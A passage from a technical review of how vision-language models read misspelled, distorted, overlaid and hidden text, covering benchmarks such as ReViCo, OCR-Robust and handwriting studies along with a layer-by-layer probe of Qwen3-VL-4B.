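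The comparison gives the two-step systems an advantage, because the direct models were all small and had to both find and read the codes, while a much stronger model found the codes for the two-step systems. Scores also vary widely within each group. Two-step systems scored 99.11% with MinerU2.5-Pro, 96.08% with docTR, 86.39% with Tesseract and 74.48% with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. Qwen3.5-4B, which read the images directly, scored 93.79%, well above Tesseract. Anyone who needs exact copies would do better to test candidate systems on their own documents, with some planted errors, than to choose a system by its type.

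## Misspellings that occur naturally in photographs and handwriting

People make particular spelling mistakes in particular contexts, unlike programs that insert misspellings at random. Examples include a bakery sign with "tongues" for "tongs" and a shop advertisement for a "SEAL" on bicycles instead of a "SALE". Testing models on such mistakes shows how well they handle the errors found in real use, but researchers have much less control over the material.

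### ReViCo's photographs and scores

ReViCo is a benchmark of misspellings in real images. To build it, Liang and Zhang had three volunteers search the web for Chinese and English pictures containing spelling errors. One volunteer marked and corrected each wrong word or character, another checked the labels, and the third settled disagreements. The error-free pictures came from an existing research collection of photographs containing text. A year later, Zhang, Liang and three colleagues expanded the study in *ReViCo* (2026), which has 730 Chinese and 499 English images, including signs, menus and product labels. They report that annotators agreed on 92.6% of the images.

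The model must list each error with its correction, or reply that there is none. Suppose the only error on the bakery sign is "tongues". A model that replies "tongues → tongs" earns full credit. One that replies "tongues → tong" gets credit for detecting the error at both the image level and the token level (a token here is a word or a Chinese character), but not for correcting it. One that flags a different word still gets credit for image detection, for which the model only has to judge whether the image contains an error. Image correction requires the model to fix every error in the image and change nothing else.

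Each measure has an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's reports that are right with the share of real errors it finds. The table shows the image-level results. The first six models are from the 2025 paper and the rest are from 2026.

| Model | Faulty images flagged (%) | Flagged images that were faulty (%) | Detection F1 | Faulty images fully corrected (%) | Correction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
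| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73.3 | 48.7 | 58.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 48.1 | 96.9 | 64.3 | 25.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.4 | 93.8 | 64.7 | 23.8 | 37.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 33.4 | 89.8 | 48.7 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 98.7 | 64.7 | 26.4 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 22.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 77.2 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6 | 82.7 | 75.6 | 27.2 | 38.4 |
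| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.7 | 87.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Seed-2.0 | 95.3 | 85.9 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |

If about half the images contain an error, a program that flagged every image would get a detection score of 66.7, higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is still more useful than such a program because it almost never raises a false alarm. GPT-5.4 flags many more of the faulty images than GPT-4o, but it corrects hardly any more of them and raises many more false alarms, so its correction score is lower.

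Liang and Zhang compared the 2025 models with two native speakers, one for each language, on 100 images, half of them faulty. The people classified 92% of the images correctly and fully corrected 41 of the 50 faulty ones. GPT-4o, the best of the models, corrected 16. On a larger sample in 2026, people corrected 82 of 100 faulty images and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 57. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-2.0 weren't compared with people on that sample, but each corrected just over 70% of the faulty images in the full set. That suggests people lead these two models by about ten percentage points, though the human figure has a standard error of nearly four points. The sample may also be harder than the full set, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on it.

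The 2026 paper has no results for Claude, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

### Why correction is harder than detection

A model can correctly detect that an image contains a misspelling while blaming the wrong word. Qwen2.5-VL 3B flagged 73.3% of the images with errors but named only 16.6% of the wrong tokens, so most of its flags were evidently based on correctly spelled words. Full correction also requires finding every mistake, and Liang and Zhang show examples in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fixes one error but misses another in the same image.

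Many of the corrections also depend on what else is in the picture. One sticker has 处 (chù, "place") where it should have 醋 (cù, "vinegar"), as the black vinegar in the containers shows. Zhang and colleagues say they required annotators to choose errors that only visual cues could resolve. ReViCo's scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can repair an obvious typo such as "prbolem", which should be much easier.

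Their experiment with perfect transcripts separates reading from understanding the scene. Qwen3-VL 235B fully corrected 20.2% of the faulty cases when it received text that people had copied from the images, and 27.1% when it saw the images, so reading the letters perfectly was evidently not enough. Seeing the scene made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter version, which fully corrected 11.5% from the transcripts and 11.1% from the images. Gemini and Seed, which did far better, were not part of this experiment.

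Error detection usually got worse when automatic transcripts replaced the human ones. Given human transcripts, Qwen3 235B, a text model, detected errors in 58.6% of the images that contained errors, but this fell to 15.1% with transcripts by HunyuanOCR, an OCR-specialised VLM. HunyuanOCR may have corrected the misspellings, leaving nothing to detect, or skipped the text that contained them.

The token scores are less reliable than the image scores. The published formulas count every corrected token as detected, so token correction should never score higher than token detection. Yet Seed-2.0 scores 83.7 on correction and 73.3 on detection, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 28.9 and 27.4. The token scores may still be useful for comparing models on the same measure, but they don't reliably measure how much harder correction is than detection.

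### Two prompting remedies

Liang and Zhang tested two changes to the prompt that require no training. In the joint OCR-and-correction approach, the model transcribes all the text in the image and then corrects it in the same reply, with the image still available. In the background approach, the model first summarises the picture, including the surroundings. The table gives F1 scores for some of the ten models they tested and the average for all ten.

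| Model | Image detection: direct | OCR first | Background first | Token correction: direct | OCR first | Background first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 58.5 | 23.6 | 51.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 64.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64.7 | 68.6 | 67.8 | 33.1 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2 | 64.9 | 51.5 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 48.7 | 68.1 | 56.1 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 25.7 |
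| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 35.6 |
| Average of all ten | 54.1 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 23.0 |

Asking models to write out the text first helped more with detection, while asking them to describe the scene helped more with correction, which makes sense if corrections depend on the surroundings. Some of the detection gains may not reflect a better ability to spot misspellings. InternVL3.5 8B's detection score rose from 33.2 to 64.9, about what it would get by flagging every image, while its token correction score improved by only 1.4 points. The smallest models mostly got worse with either prompt, and Liang and Zhang suggest that imperfect transcripts added noise.

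Part of the benefit may come simply from writing something before answering. Liang and Zhang noticed that Qwen2.5-VL 32B often added unrequested reasoning, while the 72B model kept strictly to the answer format and corrected fewer tokens. The 72B model gained the most from both prompts. A third prompt, asking for some irrelevant text first, would have tested this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues repeated only the background-prompt test on newer models. The prompt raised token correction from 35.1 to 48.9 for Qwen3-VL 235B and from 38.2 to 45.3 for GPT-5.4. It had little effect on the strongest models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro going from 80.1 to 82.2 and Seed-2.0 staying at 83.7.

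### Historical documents

Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, from late 2025, describes a test on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, about 10,000 words in total. The prompt told the model to retain spelling errors, capitals and punctuation. Gemini 3 Pro had a word error rate of 4.42%, or 1.33% excluding differences in punctuation and capitals, illegible passages and similar cases. Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 9.03% and 4.38%.

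About 61% of Gemini's errors replaced what was on the page with something more conventional, mostly in capitals, punctuation and spelling. The article says that the model sometimes corrected misspelled words but left them as written 99% of the time. It doesn't say how many misspellings the documents contained, which makes the 99% hard to check. Corrected spellings should fall within the 1.33% error rate, or about 130 words in 10,000. If the documents had 500 misspelled words, Gemini could have corrected up to about a quarter of them. If they had 2,000, it could have corrected fewer than one in fifteen.

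Asking a model to check its own transcription is unlikely to restore the original spellings. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), an earlier study of historical handwriting, found that models' scores changed by only about 1% on average when they tried to correct their own transcriptions, and that correction worked only when a different model did it.

*When Low CER is Not Enough*, the Uruguayan study that found "avejas" corrected and "permamentes" kept, shows the same tendency in 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of the military dictatorship. Every model that accepted a free-form prompt was told to preserve the spelling, so vague instructions can't explain all the corrections. The study gives four misspellings as examples but doesn't report how often the models corrected them. Surya, an OCR-specialised VLM, made fewer corrections than the other VLMs, but when a word was hard to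 read it often chose an English word instead of a Spanish one. Both results may come from a weak bias towards Spanish words.

### Pupils' handwriting

A teacher who wants to give feedback on spelling needs a transcript that contains the pupil's errors. *Recognizing Learner Handwriting Retaining Orthographic Errors for Enabling Fine-Grained Error Feedback* (2023) reports that the handwriting recognisers of the time corrected such errors. It describes transcribing 1,350 pages from a collection of German learners' writing with the errors intact and training a simple recogniser on them.

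Recognisers can also make the opposite error and add a misspelling that the writer didn't make. *Show, don't tell* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten d that looks a little like "cl". A recogniser that works character by character may return "clounut", and the pupil is then corrected for it.

Newer VLMs still correct writers' mistakes. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, tested 13 systems on handwriting that included 874 Chinese compositions by students, with the misspellings kept in the reference text. They show Qwen2.5-VL 72B and InternVL3 78B doing this silently, but they don't report how often. The scores cover all the Chinese images together, and the compositions make up only 7% of them. The best character error rate on that set was 10.42%, so many of the errors could be unrelated to spelling.

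Children's writing is probably harder for models to read than these results suggest. In *From Scribbles to Text*, Rangasrinivasan, Sumi and colleagues (2026) point out that most recognisers are trained on adult handwriting, where mirrored letters, crowded letters and spellings based on sound are rare. No More Marking, a school assessment provider that uses AI to compare pieces of writing, warns that a faulty transcription can make a pupil's work win comparisons unfairly, and advises teachers to check the transcripts.

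### Evidence of guessing in handwriting

*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) measures how far expectations about language shape errors in reading handwriting, though it doesn't look at misspellings directly. It counts how often a wrong letter turns a word into another real word. For general VLMs reading English handwriting, this happened in 57% of letter errors, against 14% for random errors of the same size. In German it was 45% against 4%, while traditional OCR stayed at the chance level of 5%.

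Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WildHandBench*, tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 handwritten documents. They called an error prior-driven if a separate language model judged the wrong passage more predictable than the correct one. Between 63% and 91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% of people's errors. The human figure is a useful baseline because a simple misreading sometimes produces a more common word by chance. The measure also counts all invented text as prior-driven, so a model's high figure may partly reflect added words.

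### What real errors leave uncontrolled

Each FaithC4 page has a correctly spelled copy, so any extra errors a model makes on the misspelled version must be due to the planted misspellings. A photograph of a misspelled sign has no such copy, so if a model misreads it, the cause could be the spelling, the lighting, an unusual typeface or the camera angle. Researchers could now make a copy by correcting the word with an image editor, then test the model on both versions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues have already done the reverse, using an image-editing model to insert errors into photographs to create training material.

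ReViCo's faulty and error-free images also come from different sources, so they may differ in more than spelling. The published scores combine Chinese and English, which hides any difference between the scripts. People who search the web for spelling mistakes tend to find striking or funny ones, which may have appeared online with captions explaining the error. A model trained on those pages could give the correction without working it out from the image.

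Guo and colleagues say that models may have seen some of their public images in training, but consider this less likely for the student work they newly collected. Generative History chose documents that seemed unlikely to be in the training data but couldn't confirm that they were absent.

The reference transcripts can also be biased. Annotators for both *OmniHandwritingOCR* and *WildHandBench* worked with drafts or suggestions from AI models. If a model corrected a misspelling and the annotator missed the change, the corrected word became the reference answer, and a system that copied the page faithfully would be marked wrong.

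## Distorted, cut and overlaid letters, with human readers as the standard

A correctly spelled word can still be hard to read if its letters are cut, covered or bent. Tests of this have to damage the letters without making them illegible, and several studies check that they are still legible by asking people to read the same images. If people can read a word that a model can't, the image still contained enough information to read it.

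### Cut idioms and overlaid words

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested nine VLMs on two sets of damaged text. The first set had 100 four-character Chinese idioms. A program cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally and joined pieces of two different characters into one shape. The second set had 100 eight-letter English words. The program drew the first four letters in red and the last four in green, then laid one half over the other, so "hardware" became "hard" and "ware" in the same place.

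Ten native readers reportedly read everything correctly. On the idioms, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, got 5.2% exactly right, and most models got under 2%. GPT-5 did best on the English words, with about 20%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that VLMs have a structural limitation. They argue that people expect written symbols to consist of parts and can reassemble them, while the models lack this expectation and may not acquire it just by getting larger.

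The gap between models and people is too large to dismiss, but the experiment only weakly supports that explanation. The more detailed of the two English prompts included the incorrect statement that "each half has been diagonally fused together", when the halves lay on top of each other in different colours. Both prompts also required the models to answer with just the word, without explanation or thinking. Working in steps should help separate two overlaid words, for example by listing the red letters before the green ones.

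Reasoning does help with other questions about images of text. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found that asking Qwen3-VL 8B to reason step by step raised its accuracy on undamaged images of text from 54.15% to 79.25%. When the same images were damaged, the model kept an average of 96.5% of its accuracy with reasoning and 90.3% without.

The idiom scoring has a separate problem. One of the three Chinese prompts asked for the idiom but didn't tell the model to return only that. The scoring program removed every non-Chinese character and required the rest to match the idiom exactly, so it would have marked a correct answer inside a Chinese sentence as wrong. Claude Opus 4.1's average similarity to the right answer was 15.5% with the basic prompt and 1.8% with this one, which is consistent with longer replies. Scores were just as poor with the other two prompts,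 which did ask for the text alone, so the scoring can't explain the whole failure.

The published scores also include no control with the same idioms intact. The two LLaVA models, which are small and open, averaged about 0.6% similarity, so they may hardly read Chinese at all. The English words include "dendrite", "cortices" and "checksum", which are harder to guess than everyday words. The recognition rates for single words are consistent with 18 attempts per word, one for each combination of model and prompt. If so, the models read "keyboard" correctly ten times, "computer" seven times and "dendrite" never. Models that couldn't separate overlaid letters at all would rarely get any word right, so they probably made out a few letters and guessed a common word that fitted. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the variation to how much the strokes collide, which better explains why no model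 recognised the common word "hardware".

The paper reports that its ten human readers made no mistakes, which is unusual, but elsewhere it calls their accuracy "near-perfect". It doesn't say how long they had or what they knew about the images beforehand. Idioms are fixed phrases, so a reader who recognises two characters can often supply the other two from memory. The human score therefore measures knowledge of Chinese idioms as well as the ability to reassemble cut characters.

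### Overlaid and hidden text in 2026

No published study appears to have tested models released in 2026 on the cut idioms or the red and green words. Two studies from 2026 used related images, and newer models still did far worse than people in both.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 images that each contain two overlaid texts, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. For example, an image can read "SORRY ROBOT" in outline and "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading. Ten people, two for each image, read 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read most of the outlined texts, but none got more than 1% of the shaded texts exactly right.

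One of the prompts here described the images accurately, unlike the English prompt in the earlier study. It told the models to read the outlines first, then ignore them and focus on the shading as if the image were blurred. This led some models to return two texts instead of one, but the second was usually unrelated to the text in the shading. Occasionally a model got a few shaded letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones.

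The researchers then shrank the images from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which erased the thin outlines. After that, the models read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded texts, and people read 98.7%. All six models can evidently read blurry letters when the image contains nothing sharper. The study used only one style of lettering and required replies in a strict format without commentary, which again left little room for written reasoning.

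*When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies text hidden in the broad light and dark areas of a picture, which people can make out by squinting or stepping back. Its 1,076 images come from a content-moderation system. Six people transcribed all of them and scored 98.6 on a 0-to-100 measure based on edit-distance similarity. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2, Claude Opus 5 22.3 and Qwen3-VL 235B 24.4. In the published examples, models reply that the image contains no text. Because people were trying to evade the moderation system, the collection probably favours cases that models miss.

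The table compares human and model scores. All are percentages of exact matches except those for the hidden text, which are similarity scores.

| Damage | Human readers | Human score | Model scores | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and recombined Chinese characters | 10 | 100 | 0–5.2 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Red half-word over green half-word | 10 | 100 | Up to about 20 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
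| Shaded text under outlined text, 512 pixels | 10 | 96.3 | 0–1.0 | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| The same images at 64 pixels | 10 | 98.7 | 93.7–100 | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Text hidden in a picture | 6 | 98.6 | 8.3–24.4 | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 |

Shrinking the images helped less reliably with hidden text. When Peng and colleagues shrank each image to 40 by 40 pixels, Qwen3-VL 235B's score rose from 24.4 to 66.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 18.2 to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's stayed below 9.

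Peng and colleagues also tested why shrinking helps, using Qwen3.5 9B. Shrinking an image removes fine texture and also gives the model fewer visual tokens to search. To separate these effects, they limited the model to 64 visual tokens and compared ordinary images with heavily blurred ones. Blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0, so fine texture had been masking the letters. Changing only the contrast helped much less.

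They then trained the same model to read the original images directly, which raised its score from 26.5 to 88.6. On two outside collections of hidden text, its scores rose from 1.8 to 44.6 and from 3.7 to 66.7. Scores on other tasks fell modestly, for example from 95.9 to 93.0 on questions about ordinary documents. The training didn't change the model's design, so the design wasn't what had kept it from reading hidden text. Cut characters may be different, but the result makes a low score alone weaker evidence of a permanent limit.

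### Handwriting-like shapes

There is little evidence on how VLMs cope with gradually more irregular letters. The simplest tests use a font that imitates handwriting. In preliminary experiments for *VISTA-Bench*, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 76.0% on MMLU with the questions as text, 68.5% with images in Arial and 64.5% with images in Brush Script. The handwriting font therefore lowered the score by 4 points more than Arial did. Two other standard fonts gave about the same results as Arial. A handwriting font is more regular than real handwriting, though, because every "a" has the same shape and every letter sits on the line.

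Elastic bending is a closer imitation. It shifts each part of the image smoothly in a slightly different direction, so straight strokes become wavy. Cheng and colleagues included it in a pilot study of 18 kinds of image damage, each applied at four strengths. They asked six VLMs 100 questions about images of text. They set the strengths so that every kind of damage changed the image about equally by a standard measure of visual similarity. The table shows the average relative accuracy loss across models and strengths for some of the 18.

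| Damage | Average relative accuracy loss (%) |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.1 |
| Blur as if through textured glass | 44.5 |
| Elastic bending | 31.0 |
| Motion blur | 29.2 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 26.9 |
| Misaligned colours | 23.0 |
| Rotation by a few degrees | 14.2 |
| Random grain (Gaussian noise) | 11.9 |
| Lower contrast | 4.4 |

Bending lowered accuracy more than most other kinds of damage did, and about twice as much as rotation. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as bending got stronger, rising at only two of the 18 steps between strengths across the six models. With rotation, it rose at seven of the 18, so turning the page slightly further had no consistent effect. The results for individual strengths are published in charts without exact figures, so an accurate curve for bending isn't available.

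These averages probably overstate the problem for strong models, because five of the six models in the pilot had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Cheng and colleagues separately tested GPT-5.1 on a larger set of questions, with the distortions at medium strength. Neither bending nor glass blur alone lowered its accuracy, and the two together lowered it by only 1.87 percentage points, from 61.62%.

Evidence from warped letters in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, supports the same conclusion. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have little trouble reading such letters. It gives examples rather than accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much warping the models can handle.

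No published test of VLMs appears to vary letter slant or baseline unevenness in measured steps. Rotation tilts a whole page, whereas in uneven handwriting each letter rises or falls separately. The handwriting-recognition results described earlier can't isolate the effect of either, because letter shapes, ink, paper and vocabulary also vary in that material.

### Blur, rotation and compression

Cheng and colleagues used a pilot study to build OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions. It applies glass blur, motion blur, elastic bending, misaligned colours and simulated snow, each at three strengths. They left out pixelation, which did the most damage in the pilot, because it soon made the letters impossible to recognise. OCR-Robust scores answers rather than transcriptions, so a model can misread some words and still answer correctly.

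The table shows results for 482 of the questions, which cover documents, signs, receipts, handwriting and similar material. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by the share retained under the most harmful of the 15 conditions.

| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Average share kept (%) | Share kept in the worst condition (%) | Accuracy in the worst condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.71 | 98.6 | 92.0 | 74.3 |
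| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning version | 79.67 | 96.1 | 87.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.69 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 59.7 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 62.86 | 93.3 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, standard version | 54.15 | 90.3 | 77.0 | 41.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcript read by GPT-5.1 | 52.90 | 90.2 | 75.3 | 39.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash lost little accuracy from most of the damage, while GPT-5.2 lost a fifth of its accuracy in its worst condition. Transcribing the page first and passing the text to a language model did not reduce the losses, probably because the second model has nothing to check a wrong transcript against. The damage reduced accuracy more on the other 330 questions, which use charts, tables and geometry diagrams, where the models kept an average of 67.6% of their accuracy in the worst condition, compared with 82.6% on the text-heavy images.

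These shares make the models look somewhat more robust than they are, because blur cannot affect answers that a model gets right without the image. In a check by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without seeing any image.

Naming a font depends on finer detail than reading does. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 VLMs on identifying the font, size, style and colour of clean text, with four options for each question. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 66.7%. Blurring the images lowered its accuracy by 17.3 points, the largest drop among the three models tested this way. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, lowered it by 10.2 points. Qwen3-VL 8B, which scored 51.1% on clean images, stayed between 46% and 53% under every kind of damage, including rotation by up to 45 degrees.

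Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between capability and fragility, but Qwen3-VL 8B's score had little room to fall. Nearly every model recognises colour, even in badly damaged images. A model that got every colour right and guessed everything else would score about 44%, which is 7 points below Qwen3-VL 8B's score on clean images and 23 below Gemini's. Blur removed about three quarters of Gemini's margin over that level, and a drop of that many points would have put Qwen3-VL 8B well below 44%. Small differences between scores are also unreliable. GPT-5.2 scored 59.9% in the main test but 53.5% on the clean images in the robustness test, and it did better with mild compression (61.8%) than without.

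The same Gemini model was among the most robust at answering questions about blurred text and the most affected by blur when naming fonts. The two benchmarks use different images and distortion strengths, but the contrast is plausible. Telling Arial from Helvetica depends on tiny details at the ends of strokes, which blur removes first, while a reader can recognise a word from its larger shapes and the words around it. A model's drop in score on the font test is therefore poor evidence of how well it reads. Neither benchmark measures how JPEG compression affects how well models read words.

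### Text altered to stop automatic reading

Some researchers deliberately distort letters to stop software from reading them. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, describe a system for teachers who don't want students to pass assignments to a chatbot. It draws the text as an image and alters it, for example by adding stripes and varying how dark the letters are. They tested it on nine university assignments and a set of school reading passages, using two traditional OCR programs, EasyOCR and Tesseract, and GOT-OCR2, a VLM specialised in OCR. The table gives character error rates in percent.

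| System | Assignments, clean | Assignments, altered | Passages, clean | Passages, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9 | 56.0 | 7.3 | 81.1 |
| Tesseract | 2.3 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 38.8 |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7 | 48.1 | 0.8 | 90.4 |

The alterations disrupted all three systems, but how much depended heavily on the text. Tesseract read nothing in the altered assignments but well over half the characters in the altered passages, while GOT-OCR2 did much worse on the passages. GOT-OCR2 already misread almost a third of the characters in the clean assignments, so its result on the altered ones is weak evidence of the alterations' effect.

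Salaun and colleagues next gave the extracted text to ChatGPT and asked it to do the assignments. Its error rate, averaged over the three systems, rose from 7.4% with clean originals to 55.6% with altered ones. EasyOCR's transcripts had 96.7% of their words wrong, but ChatGPT's error rate with them was only 22.2%. Extra space between letters probably split many words into pieces. A split word counts as wrong even when its letters are right, but a language model can often rejoin the pieces.

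ChatGPT was never given the images in this experiment, so the study doesn't show whether the method would stop a current general-purpose VLM if a student uploaded a screenshot directly. It also offers little evidence that people can still read the text. Four experts in typography, design and psychology gave their opinions in interviews, but nobody measured reading speed or comprehension. All four found vertical stripes readable and diagonal ones unreadable, and the combined version used for the main results apparently had angled stripes.

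A second set of experiments shows how sharply errors can rise as changes to an image get stronger. The researchers changed the pixels in selected lines in ways tailored to each system, at four strengths, each double the last. Tesseract's character error rate on those lines of the assignments was 4.7%, 4.4%, 6.7% and 48.6%, and EasyOCR's followed almost the same pattern. A test at a single strength could therefore make the same system look either robust or very error-prone.

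### Why a lookalike letter is easier than a cut one

Lookalike characters leave most of a word's image unchanged, so the visual tokens for "rea11y" should be similar to those for "really". The language prior also favours "really". MIXAR's slower decline on lookalikes and the small rises in error for most systems on FaithC4 are consistent with this explanation.

Cutting a character and joining its pieces to another's preserves the strokes but changes the shapes they form. The nearest familiar shape may be a different character, in which case the language prior strengthens the wrong reading. Qwen2-VL 7B had the highest average similarity on the cut idioms, 24.4%, but got none exactly right. A model would score about the same by recognising one character in four.

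Overlaying two halves of a word creates a different difficulty, because one visual token can cover parts of both a red letter and a green letter. To read either half, the model has to group strokes of the same colour across several tokens. Its training images probably seldom required this. In the images with outlined and shaded text, the model read the sharper text rather than the blurrier one.

Peng and colleagues measured something similar inside Qwen3.5 9B. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that its vision encoder computes and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting whether an image contained hidden text, but at best 0.72 at identifying Chinese characters and 0.61 at identifying Latin letters. At one layer, the score for identifying characters was 0.77 when the classifier used only the patches that the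 strokes passed through, and 0.68 when it used the same number of random patches from the area around them. The encoder evidently detects the text but represents the identity of its characters weakly, and the useful information is hard to find. These letters were hidden rather than cut, so the explanation may not fully apply to cut letters.

The two kinds of test also differ in how much they damage the text. Lookalike experiments usually change a minority of the letters, while the cut idioms and overlaid words have no intact characters from which to infer the rest. Heavy enough lookalike damage also makes a model fail, as it did with MIXAR. Nobody appears to have run a fairer comparison, which would alter the same number of letters in the same sentences, using lookalikes in one version and cuts in the other.

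Even then, a model could get the right answer from context, so the comparison would also need random strings. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that similar-looking errors in a VLM's transcription can depend on the image to different degrees, and the same is presumably true of correct readings.

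## Measurements inside the model while it reads a misspelled word

Scores on answers and transcripts show what a model got wrong but not how the error arose. Some researchers therefore compare the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer when it reads a misspelled word with those it computes when it reads the correct spelling.

A language model works in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its state, which the next layer updates. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result. The usual way to compare two states, a and b, is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them when they are treated as vectors:

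cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by |a| × |b|, the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

### The probe of Qwen3-VL-4B

Lee and colleagues picked one word at random from each of 500 English pages and highlighted it in yellow. They showed Qwen3-VL-4B each page with the word intact, scrambled, altered with lookalikes or replaced by random letters, and asked it to reply with only the highlighted word. The language model in Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. At every fourth layer and the last one, the researchers recorded the output of the feed-forward step for the final token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. They then compared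 the outputs for the damaged and intact versions.

They also measured how much attention the model gave to the highlighted part of the image as it produced the first token of its answer. A ratio of 2 means twice as much attention as when the word was intact.

| Layer | Similarity, scrambles | Similarity, lookalikes | Similarity, random letters | Attention ratio, scrambles | Attention ratio, lookalikes | Attention ratio, random letters |
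|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 12 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.952 | 0.932 | 0.914 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| 32 | 0.882 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 1.93 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| 35 | 0.602 | 0.469 | 0.321 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

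The states of the prompt's final token are almost identical across versions up to layer 12, begin to separate at layer 16 and differ most at the last layer. The prompt is the same in every version, so these states can differ only after attention has brought the token information about the highlighted word. The separation shows roughly when that information arrives, so the model may distinguish the spellings before layer 16.

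Measurements taken at the word itself can give a curve of the opposite shape. *Word Form Matters* compared Llama models' internal states for scrambled and intact words of at least ten letters, given as text tokens. The states were unrelated at the first layer, because the scrambled word consisted of different tokens, but became more similar in later layers. By the last layer, the similarity was close to 1 when the scramble moved a quarter of the inner letters and about 0.5 when it moved all of them. Removing all the other words in the sentence hardly changed the result, so the models were rebuilding the word mainly from its letters. Lee and colleagues' probe doesn't follow the visual tokens that contain the word, so it can't show whether a VLM does something similar.

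### Which words the model rewrote

Qwen3-VL-4B read 96.4% of the intact words correctly. It exactly copied 69.2% of the scrambles, 62.8% of the lookalikes and 76.2% of the random strings. Most of its errors were within two edits of the damaged spelling. It rewrote 4.9% of the scrambles, 6.0% of the lookalikes and none of the random strings, which bear no resemblance to the original word. The rate for scrambles is higher than the estimate of about 1% for the same model on whole pages.

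These percentages correspond to 20 of 409 scrambles and 30 of 500 lookalikes. Lee and colleagues don't explain why 91 scrambles are missing, but shuffling a short word sometimes leaves it unchanged, and they probably excluded those cases. They seem to have kept them in the layer averages, though. The 409 words have an average similarity of about 0.52 at layer 35, and adding 91 words with a similarity near 1 would raise it to the published 0.60. If they did keep them, real scrambles changed the model's internal state nearly as much as lookalikes did.

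Lee and colleagues sorted the scrambles into four equal groups by their similarity at layer 35. The model rewrote no words in the two least similar groups, one in the next, and 19 in the most similar group, which had an average similarity of 0.73. The paper gives the rate in that group as 4.66%, but this is a share of all 409 scrambles. The model rewrote nearly 19% of the roughly 102 words in the group.

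Rewriting also depended on word length. The table covers scrambles only.

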